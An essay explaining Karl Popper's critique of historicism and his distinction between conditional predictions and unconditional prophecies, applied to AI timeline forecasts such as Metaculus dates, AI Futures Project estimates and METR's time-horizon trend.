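# Popper on historical prophecy and conditional prediction, and what the distinction means for AI forecasts

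## What Popper meant by historicism

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was a philosopher from Vienna who spent most of his career in London and wrote mainly about the natural sciences. Outside philosophy, he is best known for defending liberal democracy and attacking a view he called historicism. This is roughly the view that social scientists should forecast the course of history, much as astronomers forecast the positions of the planets. Popper thought nobody could do this scientifically. He accepted predictions of the form "if people do X, Y will follow", and thought reformers could not work without them, but he rejected large historical forecasts with no condition attached. People now make both kinds of forecast about artificial intelligence, and Popper's distinction offers one way to ask which of them deserve trust.

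In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper defines historicism as an approach to the social sciences that assumes "historical prediction is their principal aim" and that scholars can achieve this aim by discovering the "rhythms", "patterns", "laws" or "trends" beneath the evolution of history. Someone who studies past revolutions to predict the next one is probably a historicist. An economist who predicts that a rent ceiling will cause a housing shortage is not, because she makes no claim about where society as a whole is heading.

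The word "historicism" has caused some confusion because historians often use it for nearly the opposite view, that we should understand each period in its own terms and distrust general laws. Popper says he chose the label because it was unfamiliar and would spare him quarrels about words. He also says he built up the historicist case himself, adding arguments that, to his knowledge, no historicist had put forward, so that he could attack the position in its strongest form. Because his target is partly his own construction, his criticism is easier to apply to people he never read, provided they share the historicist assumptions.

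### The texts and the thinkers he had in view

In a historical note to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper dates the book's main thesis to the winter of 1919–20, when he was seventeen, long before he published it. He had the outline by 1935 and first read it as a paper early in 1936, at a friend's house in Brussels. He explains in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that he held the paper back because he thought the Social Democrats were the only force on the continent still resisting tyranny and any published criticism of Marxism would weaken them. Hitler's occupation of Austria in March 1938 changed his mind. By then he was teaching in New Zealand. His friends there could not follow one section of the paper, so he expanded it as he revised, and the expansion grew into a separate and much longer book.

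That book was *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). The journal *Mind* turned down the original paper, and *Economica*, whose acting editor was the economist Friedrich Hayek, printed it in three parts in 1944 and 1945. The paper came out in English as a book only in 1957, with a new preface in which Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. The third relevant text is a short address, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", which he gave at a philosophy congress in Amsterdam in 1948 and reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). It gives the most compact statement of the difference between the predictions he accepted and the prophecies he rejected.

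Popper's first title for *The Open Society* was "False Prophets: Plato—Hegel—Marx", which names most of the thinkers he called historicists. Marx is the most important of them. On Popper's reading, Marx saw history as a succession of economic systems in which capitalism's own instability would bring on a revolution, followed by communism, the last system. Hegel had told a similar story about ideas, whose conflicts drive history toward a final reconciliation. Plato described a decline, in which the ideal city decays into rule by soldiers, then by the rich, then by the people, and finally into dictatorship. *The Poverty of Historicism* also discusses two nineteenth-century theorists of progress, Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill. Comte thought that human thought passes through three stages, the last of them scientific. Mill thought that the central task of social science was to find the law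 by which each state of society produces the next.

Popper calls both Plato and Marx historicists, which hides a difference over how much people can do about the course of events. Plato expected decline and hoped to stop it, and Popper reads the city in the *Republic* as a design for preventing change. Marx expected an improvement that nobody could stop. Popper's readings are also open to dispute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, classicists accused him of taking Plato out of his historical context and relying on tendentious translations, and they did expose errors in his scholarship. But whether he was fair to Plato matters little for the argument about prediction, because a historicist forecast has the same weaknesses whoever makes it.

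### Foretelling revolutions

Popper's address of 1948 separates two historicist doctrines, one about social science and one about politics.

The doctrine about social science starts from astronomy. Newton's theory lets astronomers say where the planets will stand centuries from now, and the historicist concludes that long-range prediction is possible in principle. If astronomers can foretell eclipses, sociologists should be able to foretell revolutions. (Popper's reply turns on what is special about the solar system, and it belongs with his account of conditional prediction.)

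In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper's historicist concedes that an exact calendar of social events, like the tables of star positions that sailors use, is impossible. A forecast of a revolution will be uncertain in its details and timing. But the historicist thinks the forecast's scope and importance make up for this vagueness. Popper calls such long-term predictions "large-scale forecasts."

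The historicist then makes a clever argument for forecasting on the largest possible scale. Little but details changes in a short time, so short-term social forecasts can deal only with details, and an inexact forecast of details is nearly useless. If vagueness is unavoidable in social science, it therefore harms short-term forecasts most, and only large-scale forecasts are worth attempting.

Some Marxists did argue this way. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, a study of Marxist thought in Poland, reports the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin's view that Marxists could predict the direction of social processes but not when events would occur, because they did not know the "velocity" of those processes. Bukharin was otherwise sure that events had confirmed the theory. It is hard to see what could have shown him wrong, because a year without a revolution does not refute a forecast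 that gives no date.

Falsifiability was close to the centre of Popper's philosophy of science. He held that a theory counts as scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that Marx's theory met this test at first because it made real predictions, but that when these failed, Marx's followers added assumptions until the theory fitted whatever had happened. A vague forecast may still turn out to be true, but nobody can learn from it in the meantime because nothing that happens counts against it.

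### The birth-pangs doctrine and the duty to help

Historicism's doctrine about politics follows from its doctrine about social science. If the laws of history fix the main course of events, politicians cannot choose where society goes and can only make the journey easier. Popper takes the formula from the preface to *Capital*, where Marx writes that once a society has discovered the natural law of its own movement, it can neither leap over the phases of its development nor abolish them by decree, but it can shorten and lessen the birth-pangs.

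Popper notes that a historicist of this kind need not be a fatalist, and many of the people he had in mind were extremely active. But they thought the only reasonable activity was the sort that goes along with the coming change, which Popper compares to midwifery. Their view rules out choosing among several possible futures, or proceeding by the small, reversible reforms that Popper preferred and called piecemeal social engineering.

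Historicism had consequences in the Austria and Germany of Popper's youth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was appalled that Marxists in effect welcomed fascism because they saw it as a necessary step toward the collapse of capitalism and the victory of communism.

Popper's moral objection to historicism came from experience. In *Unended Quest*, he says that communist propaganda converted him in the spring of 1919, when he was sixteen, and that he regarded himself as a communist for two or three months. Shortly before his seventeenth birthday, unarmed young socialists, urged on by the communists, tried to help some communist prisoners escape from the central police station in Vienna. The police opened fire and killed several of the demonstrators.

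The brutality of the police shocked Popper, and so did his own part in the affair. He felt that as a Marxist he shared responsibility for the deaths, at least in principle, because Marxists held that they should intensify the class struggle to bring socialism sooner. They justified the deaths by claiming that capitalism was killing more people than the whole revolution would. Popper asked himself whether any science could support that calculation, which weighed people who had just died in the street against people who would be saved only if the future society arrived and turned out as the theory promised. Watkins (1997), who was Popper's student and later his successor at the London School of Economics, writes in a memoir that the shooting turned Popper against Marxism more than against the police.

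Popper says it took him some years to work out how the Marxist argument had caught him. He came to think that at its heart was a historical prophecy joined to an unspoken moral law: "Help to bring about the inevitable!" In a late interview with the Italian journalist Giancarlo Bosetti, he explained why he called this a trap. If socialism must come, and must come with violence wherever people resist it, then anyone who knows this and still resists is partly to blame for the deaths. On this view, opposition is a crime, and the party leaders' mistakes matter little because the party is fighting for what has to come in the end.

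There are three objections here, and they are not equally strong. The first is that the premise is false, because nobody has the knowledge that the argument needs. Popper thought it terrible to claim knowledge that made it "a duty to risk the lives of other people" for a dogma or a dream. The second is that the conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true. An event is not good just because it will happen, and if it is bad, a decent person may want to delay it or refuse to take part. The third is that someone who believes history has already settled the outcome can avoid responsibility for his own acts by treating them as details in a process he did not choose. Popper answers this in the final paragraph of *The Open Society*: "Instead of posing as prophets we must become the makers of our fate."

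A fourth charge is that it is absurd to help along what will happen anyway. This charge seems to me weaker against Marx than people often suppose.

A midwife does not decide whether there will be a birth, but she can affect how long it takes and who survives. If the forecast were sound, helping would make sense.

Popper's story is one man's memory, written down half a century later, so it cannot show that belief in inevitability usually has this effect, but it does show how the effect can come about. In his account, he and his friends suppressed a small doubt out of loyalty, then a larger one because they wanted to prove that the sacrifice had been worth it.

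Some critics see the same trap in current thinking about AI. The blogger vmasrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, makes this charge against longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. On this account, they treat superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as inevitable and put the duty to bring it about safely ahead of relieving present suffering. The comparison is only partly fair. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom vmasrani quotes at length, writes about what follows *if* humanity reaches safety and urges action because it may not, whereas Marx's followers thought their outcome was certain. The comparison better fits the argument that others will build a dangerous system anyway, so the only responsible course is to build it carefully. That argument has the same form as the birth-pangs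 doctrine, and it is only as strong as the claim that others will build the system regardless.

### Three kinds of statement about AI

Writers make different kinds of claims about the future of AI, and Popper's objections apply to some more than others.

A *timeline claim* states when some level of AI will arrive, usually as a date or as a probability by a date. An example is "There is an even chance that by 2033 AI will be able to do any job that a person can do at a computer." Such a claim has no "if", so it looks like the prophecies that Popper rejected. But it names a year, which Bukharin would not do.

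A *scenario* describes a course of events as one possible future, with or without a probability. It might read, "In 2028 a company automates its own research, its rivals cut back their safety testing to keep up, and governments don't understand what has happened until the following year." The writer may not be predicting these events, even though the passage sounds like history written in advance.

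A *policy-contingent risk estimate* gives a probability of harm for each policy that people might adopt. An invented example is "The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 2 per cent if governments license the largest training runs, and 8 per cent if they do not." This has the form that Popper accepted, because its condition is something people can do, though there may be little evidence for either number.

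## Conditional predictions and unconditional prophecies

Popper distinguishes conditional predictions, which have the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place," from unconditional prophecies, which simply state "Y will take place." In his 1948 address, he claims that the ordinary predictions of science are conditional, even though the most famous ones, such as the dates of eclipses, look unconditional.

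Popper gives everyday examples of conditional predictions. If the water in a kettle gets hot enough, it will boil. A physicist can warn that a boiler will explode under certain conditions. An economist can warn that a black market will develop if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal trading. Neither expert claims that the event will happen. The physicist's warning is useful even though she doesn't know whether anyone will let the pressure in the boiler rise.

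The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Popper makes a stronger claim, that a typical scientific prediction asserts that certain changes will come about "if and only if" certain events happen first. Popper's own examples need only the "if". A boiler with a jammed safety valve will explode, but so will one with a cracked seam, so checking the valve is not enough to make the boiler safe. To know what fixing the valve would achieve, someone needs another conditional prediction, about what happens when the valve works. Similarly, anyone using a forecast of what happens under an AI policy also needs a forecast of what happens under the alternative.

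### From a law to an eclipse

Popper thinks a forecast without an "if" can be scientific. Scientists can derive one from a conditional prediction, provided they also know that the condition holds. His example is a four-step derivation about scarlet fever.

1. There is a law: people with scarlet fever develop a certain kind of rash.
2. The law implies a conditional prediction about a particular patient: if she has scarlet fever, she will develop the rash.
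3. Her physician examines her and finds that she does have scarlet fever. Popper calls a statement like this "historical", meaning that it reports a particular fact.
4. It follows that she will develop the rash.

The last step uses modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Y" from "if X, then Y" and "X". The conclusion has no "if" because the physician's diagnosis supplies X. So Popper faults prophecy for lacking a derivation, and the missing "if" is only a symptom of that. He remarks that someone can also prophesy on the strength of a dream, and that the prophecy may even come true by accident.

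The physician's prediction is easy because the condition already holds and the rash will follow soon. Long-range forecasts are harder. On 12 August 2026 the Moon's shadow crossed Spain, as astronomers had known for decades it would. They knew the laws of motion and gravity and the positions and velocities of the Sun, Earth and Moon. But they also had to assume that nothing would knock the Moon off course in the meantime, and forecasters in most fields cannot justify a similar assumption about the future.

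Popper thinks that astronomers do have the right, because the solar system is "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". He doesn't define these words, but his reasons make them fairly clear. The solar system is isolated because immense empty space separates it from anything heavy enough to disturb it, which he calls an accident. It is stationary because the same bodies, with nearly the same masses, keep moving under the same laws. It is recurrent because the same motions repeat, so astronomers have had thousands of years of eclipses to use in correcting their calculations.

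Recurrence seems less necessary for long-term prophecy than isolation and stability. Astronomers can use the same laws to work out the path of a comet that will pass the Sun once and never return. Popper could reply that the comet is passing through a system whose other motions do repeat, but he probably claims a little too much when he says that long-term prophecies are possible only for recurrent systems. His argument about society doesn't depend on this claim, because society is neither isolated nor stationary.

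Outside astronomy, Popper finds systems of this kind mainly in biology. The life cycles of organisms repeat, and biologists can predict them as long as they ignore slow evolutionary changes. Some long-range social forecasts rely on the same regularity. A demographer can estimate how many seventy-year-olds a country will have in 2060 because those people are already alive and death rates usually change slowly. Human ageing is about as stable as anything in social life, though a war or a wave of migration could make the estimate wrong.

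Popper says that society as a whole, by contrast, changes and develops, and that most of this development never repeats. Scientific discoveries and other novelties create situations quite unlike any that came before. This weakens the derivation because there are no earlier cases from which to learn the law, and nobody can guarantee that today's conditions will still hold in fifty years.

Popper also claims that historicists don't even try to derive their prophecies in this way. His best evidence is Marx's use of the dialectic, Hegel's theory that conflicts drive history. Marx wrote that capitalism begets its own negation "with the inexorability of a law of Nature". A physician can check whether a patient has scarlet fever, but it is hard to see how anyone would check whether an economic system has reached the point of begetting its negation.

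This is fair to the passage Popper quotes, but Marx also reasoned from how competing firms behave to the concentration of ownership, and from there to the growing misery and revolt of the workers. An economist could test each of these steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson (1980) contends that Marx's economics survives Popper's critique, and that Popper never shows that laws of social development are impossible. So Marx probably did have a derivation. Popper is more convincing when he says that no such derivation could succeed, because even sound economic laws would yield the revolution only if their conditions lasted until it came.

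Popper concedes that there is "undoubtedly some repetitiveness" in the way new religions and new tyrannies arise, and that a student of history can foresee them to a limited degree by comparing them with earlier instances. He counts this as conditional prediction because the student is studying the conditions under which tyrannies arise. Suppose, to invent a case, she finds that elected leaders who take over the courts and then postpone an election seldom give up power. If she sees a leader doing both, she has good reason to expect a tyranny, but the same knowledge would not have let her name the country thirty years earlier. Popper says that the method "does not take us very far" with history as a whole, because the most striking developments don't repeat.

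Some questions about AI fall under this concession. Businesses have often been slow to reorganise their work around new machines, and governments have often regulated them only after accidents. A forecaster who expects the same with AI is comparing instances, as Popper's student does. She has no earlier instances to compare if she is forecasting when a machine will first be able to do all of a person's intellectual work.

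### The same derivation with probabilities

People who make forecasts about AI seldom claim certainty, so they need a form of the derivation that works with probabilities. Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster thinks that advanced AI has a probability of 0.5 of arriving by 2030 if governments do not regulate it strictly, and 0.1 if they do. She gives strict regulation a probability of 0.3, and therefore gives 0.7 to its absence. Her unconditional probability of advanced AI by 2030 is

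(0.5 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38.

The forecaster weights each conditional probability by how likely its condition is and adds the results, a rule called the law of total probability. Popper's derivation is the extreme case. If she were certain that governments would not regulate, and certain that AI would then arrive, the sum would be 1 and she could state her forecast without the "if".

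A minister who hears only "38 per cent by 2030" cannot tell that this forecaster thinks strict regulation would cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. Another forecaster might think that regulation makes no difference, and give 0.38 with or without it. A third might give 0.8 without regulation and 0.1 with it, and put the chance of regulation at 0.6. Her total is also 0.38 (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). All three would publish the same figure but give the minister very different advice.

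Forecasters can also disagree about the total while agreeing about AI. Suppose two forecasters both accept probabilities of 0.5 without regulation and 0.1 with it, but one gives regulation a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.9. Their totals are 0.38 and 0.14. They disagree only about what governments will do, although they appear to be arguing about technology. Popper would not have trusted either of them much to predict what governments will do, and publishing the totals might change it.

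The forecaster's 0.5 has the form of a conditional prediction, since it is a forecast of what will happen if something else does. But Popper's conditional predictions come from laws, which hold wherever their conditions do, and nobody has a law from which 0.5 follows. The forecaster relies on judgement, comparisons with other technologies and perhaps a model. Her 0.1 could even be low because governments are likely to regulate only in worlds where progress is already slow, rather than because regulation slows progress. In that case, 0.1 would be the right probability on learning that governments had regulated, but not necessarily if someone made them regulate.

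Popper's objection to calling theories probable does not rule out forecasts that give probabilities to events. He was happy to give probabilities to events himself, such as the fall of a die. In the preface to *Conjectures and Refutations*, he says that tests can never establish a theory as true, or even as probable "in the sense of the probability calculus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he preferred improbable theories, because a theory that claims more is less likely to be true and easier to test.

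Popper's "The Propensity Interpretation of Probability", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1959, treats a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result. A loaded die, for example, has a different tendency to land on six than a fair one. On this account every probability depends on conditions, so 0.5 and 0.1 could in principle describe the tendencies of an unregulated AI industry and a regulated one. But we can't check those tendencies by rerunning the 2020s, as we can check a die's by throwing it again.

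The difference is greatest in testing. A single case of X without Y refutes "if X, then Y". If governments don't regulate and advanced AI doesn't arrive by 2030, that doesn't refute the forecaster's 0.5, because she gave that outcome an even chance. A long record could show that about half of the events to which she gives 0.5 happen, which would be evidence of her good judgement but only indirect evidence about regulation. If governments never regulate, nobody can test her 0.1.

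A conditional probability comes closer to what Popper had in mind when it rests on a mechanism that people can check piece by piece. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a forecast of this kind. The paper models how the time horizon of AI systems depends on computing power. The time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The paper then uses OpenAI's spending on computing from 2018 to 2025, and the company's own projections up to 2030, to estimate how long a slowdown in spending would delay progress.

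The model corresponds to Popper's law, and the spending figures correspond to his statement that the conditions hold. Both are weaker than their counterparts in astronomy. The model is based on a few years of data, and a company's projection of its own spending is a forecast that the company may revise. The researchers call the result "primarily illustrative". Still, other people can test the parts separately. For example, the model's estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year agrees with a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues.

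### The objection that an "if" is only grammar

A critic could say that Popper's distinction is superficial, because anyone can add an "if" to any prophecy. A Marxist can say that the revolution will come if capitalism goes on developing as it has so far. The critic can also point out that no list of conditions is ever complete. Water in a sealed vessel won't boil at the usual temperature, because the pressure rises with the heat. Shortages and price controls may not produce a black market in wartime if people are patriotic enough. Popper introduces his conditions for a black market with "such as" and adds one with "say", so he evidently knew that the list was incomplete. Economists cover the unlisted conditions with the phrase "other things being equal". But then anyone who uses a conditional prediction is also making a small prophecy that other things will be equal.

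A forecast can be conditional and certainly true but still useless, as in "If everything needed for superintelligence by 2030 happens, superintelligence will arrive by 2030."

But conditions differ, and one important difference is whether anyone can find out that the condition holds before the predicted event happens. A physician can diagnose scarlet fever before the rash appears, but no one can be sure that capitalism has developed far enough for a revolution until the revolution happens. Another difference is whether anyone can bring the condition about. A government can impose or lift price controls, so an economist's warning that they lead to black markets is useful to it.

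The risk in assuming "other things being equal" also varies widely from case to case. An engineer who has tested a hundred boilers knows fairly well which other things matter and can check them on the next one. Someone who predicts the state of the world in 2050 doesn't know what the other things are. This is a difference of degree, so the critic may fairly say that Popper drew too sharp a line, but the difference is still large.

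### The conditions in real AI forecasts

Forecasters published many timeline claims in 2026, and the conditions they attached to them, where they attached any, vary a great deal.

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from members of the public. In late October 2026 its median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI system was 3 September 2027. For the first general AI system it was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Neither question has a condition in its title. The forecasters must have had some opinion about regulation, war and investment and averaged over the possibilities, as in the invented example above, but a reader cannot work back from a date to those opinions.

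The dates also move. In February 2025 the median for the second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2030, and over the next twenty months it moved seven months later. The date for weakly general AI was June 2028 in an earlier copy of the Metaculus list from 2026, and it then moved earlier, to September 2027. Forecasters may have seen new evidence about the technology or changed their minds about how governments and investors would behave, but the dates alone do not show which.

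Other forecasts give a date on the assumption that the event will happen. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047. The report used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80 per cent.

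Reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out this condition. If there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives this century, and an even chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent, and the odds become even some years later. This is rough, because the 80 per cent and the 2050 are separate medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

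Metaculus also has a group of questions about the world five years after AGI. Forecasters there gave a 1 per cent chance that humans would be extinct by then, although nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. They expected about 40 per cent of working-age Americans to have jobs, compared with around 60 per cent recently, but only 28 people had answered, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 18 to 56 per cent. People could recognise when the condition in these questions had been met. But AGI could arrive after careful preparation or after none, and the 1 per cent is an average over both, so a government cannot learn from it how to make extinction less likely.

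A common condition in AI forecasts is that a trend continues. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if the growth in time horizons measured by the research group METR continues, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. The condition is of some use, because if growth slows early in 2027, readers will know that the forecast no longer applies. But they can check the condition only by watching what Anthropic is forecasting. Nobody can decide that the trend will continue, because it is the combined result of what many companies do. A government that wanted to slow it down could not learn from Anthropic's forecast how much any particular measure would achieve.

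The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, took some time to settle on the condition it uses in its forecasts. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

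In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about what these dates meant. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasters had allowed for the possibility that governments would slow AI down, but they had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed that governments would not. They have now agreed that all their forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than allowing for various levels of slowdown. In the invented example, this would mean publishing the 0.5 instead of the 0.38.

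The August update shows the derivation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as productive as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to engineers who are 20 times as productive, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. But the current productivity factor is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and starting from there would move the date to the spring of 2030.

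The group also made estimates from the revenue of AI companies and from METR's measurements, and was surprised and somewhat encouraged that all the methods led to similar dates. But the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. If progress continued at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead is more cautious. The model gave him a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035, but he thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent.

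Stating the condition made these forecasts clearer but harder to test. If a company delays a model for six months to do safety tests, and 2028 then passes without an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo can say that his condition failed because progress was slower than was technically feasible. The group could reduce this problem by stating in advance how much delay would count as failing the condition.

The condition is also of limited use to someone deciding what to do. No government or company can bring about progress at the fastest feasible speed by itself, and a government considering slowing AI down needs to know what would happen if it did. The AI Futures Project seems to be moving toward forecasts of that kind. It has changed its model to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, and it says this lets it predict the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available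 for AI development.

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious forecast is already conditional on an action. *AI 2040*, a scenario the group published in July 2026, describes how the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040 by acting decisively. In the scenario, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but a recommendation of this sort has to contain predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario lays out both the best course of action the group could find and "what would happen if we took it".

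The action is a verified agreement between the two countries, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists its main provisions. The agreement would prohibit the very rapid progress that might follow from AI systems doing AI research, and would require companies to publish what they do in their largest training data centres. It would let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities. It would be reversible, because the two sides would destroy the computing power built under the deal if it broke down.

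This is the only one of these forecasts that would guide action in Popper's sense. He thought the practical role of social science was to help people understand the more remote consequences of possible actions, and so choose among them "more wisely". A president deciding whether to sign such an agreement can compare 2040 with 2030, but the Metaculus dates, Anthropic's trend and the institute's 2050 don't show what difference signing would make.

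It does not follow that the 2040 date is reliable. An agreement that starts soon would have to last well over a decade, through several changes of government in at least the United States, with each side always tempted to cheat. The forecasters need to know how both societies would behave over that time, which is the long-range prophecy that Popper thought impossible. Their evidence that an agreement would slow AI down at first is much better than their evidence for 2040.

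The probability that anyone will sign the agreement is separate from the prediction of what it would achieve. According to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. He could do this without changing his mind about the plan's effects, just as the forecaster in the invented example could raise the probability of regulation from 0.3 to 0.9 and leave the conditional probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 unchanged.

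A reasonable objection is that people routinely act on unconditional forecasts. Nobody can control the rain, but a forecast of rain is still a good reason to take an umbrella. Similarly, a school board planning its curriculum has no influence over when advanced AI arrives, but it might do well to look at the Metaculus dates. Popper describes the hope of profiting from prophecy by "adjusting our policy to it" as one of the oldest dreams of mankind, but people already benefit from rain forecasts in this way.

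Part of Popper's point survives. Someone who takes an umbrella also believes that carrying it will keep her drier, which is a conditional prediction about her own action. The school board needs to know what its pupils will gain if it changes the curriculum, and it can't learn that from a date. Governments and companies whose decisions help determine when AI arrives are mistaken if they treat the date like the weather, as something they can't influence. A minister who does so will think she can only prepare for 2030, just as Marx's politicians could only ease the birth-pangs.

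Some of Popper's contemporaries drew a gloomier conclusion from the failure of prophecy. Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international politics, wrote in 1947 that uncertainty affects the practical usefulness of the social sciences as well as their theories. Popper replied that only a disappointed historicist would despair at this, because physics would still be useful even if it could not predict a single eclipse. Metaculus's range for the arrival of general AI, 2028 to 2036, is a serious problem for someone who thinks governments must know the date before they can act. It matters much less to a regulator who wants to know whether limiting computing power would slow AI down, since she can learn a good deal about that without knowing the date.

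## Why a trend is not a law, and what follows for AI timelines

Several of the forecasts just described extend a trend. Anthropic's forecast for 2027 assumes that time horizons will keep growing as they have, and Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder assumes that a gain in productivity will keep doubling every five months. In sections 27 and 28 of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper accepts that extending a trend is sometimes legitimate but argues that historicists misuse it.

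### Laws, trends and absolute trends

A law holds for every case of a certain kind, whereas a trend is a fact about one period of history. If it is a law that copper conducts electricity, any copper found in future will conduct it too. London's population grew throughout the nineteenth century, but that did not guarantee growth in the twentieth, and after 1939 it shrank for decades.

In section 27 Popper argues that there is no law of evolution, for living things or for human societies, because the evolution of each is a unique process. Life on Earth obeys laws, such as those of heredity and mechanics, but a description of its whole development is only a record of one sequence of events. A scientist may guess a law from a single case, and may even guess right, but she then has to test it on new cases, and there is no second history of mankind to test it on. Watching a unique process closely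 won't reveal its next stage either. In Popper's example, someone who had only ever seen one caterpillar could study it as carefully as possible and still not foresee the butterfly.

In section 28 Popper describes what it takes to explain an event, such as a thread breaking. We need a law, that every thread of this structure breaks under a load of more than one pound, and two facts, that this thread has that structure and that someone hung two pounds on it. The derivation has the same form as the scarlet fever one, but here we start from the event and work back to what produced it.

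Popper does not object to a trend that someone has explained in this way. He discusses Marx's trend toward an "accumulation of means of production", the steady growth in a society's stock of machines and factories. The trend may be real, but Popper would not expect it to last in a population that was shrinking fast. The population might shrink for reasons outside economics, and he suggests that industry itself could cause this by harming people's bodies. An explained trend lasts only as long as its conditions do, and some of those conditions may themselves be trends.

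Popper rejects "absolute trends", which people expect to continue whatever the conditions. They are the basis of unconditional prophecies, and he calls the confusion of trends with laws "the central mistake of historicism". His remedy is to keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear, because countless conditions might matter and there is no other way to find out which ones do. But the historicist, Popper says, "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change", even though he scolds other people for failing to imagine that their little worlds could change.

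Some trends do last a very long time. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the pattern held for more than 50 years, although Moore later lengthened the doubling time to two years. "Moore's law" was never a law in Popper's sense, but someone who used it in 1980 to predict the chips of 1982 would have done well. So "that's only a trend" is a weak criticism of a short forecast. It gets stronger as the forecast gets longer, because the conditions behind the trend have more time to change, and it is strongest when the forecaster hasn't said what those conditions are.

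### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI is the growth of the time horizon, which METR measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. A curve of this type has the form

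chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, b is a number that fixes how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

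In January 2026, METR published new estimates from a larger set of tasks (METR 2026). The most capable model in the table, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the full series since 2019, every 130.8 days if the fit starts in 2023, and every 88.6 days if it starts in 2024. Extending any of these trends by two years means doubling 320 minutes 730/d times, where d is the doubling time in days.

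| Period used for the trend | Doubling time (days) | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 3.7 | about 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 5.6 | about 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 8.2 | about 1,600 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two weeks of full-time work, and 1,600 hours is about 40 weeks. The starting point is uncertain too, but METR's interval for Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, spans a factor of about four, whereas the choice of period changes the result by a factor of 23. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* therefore gives arithmetically sound advice that policymakers should watch the slope more than the current value. But it adds the condition "if that trend continues", and the chart can't show whether it will.

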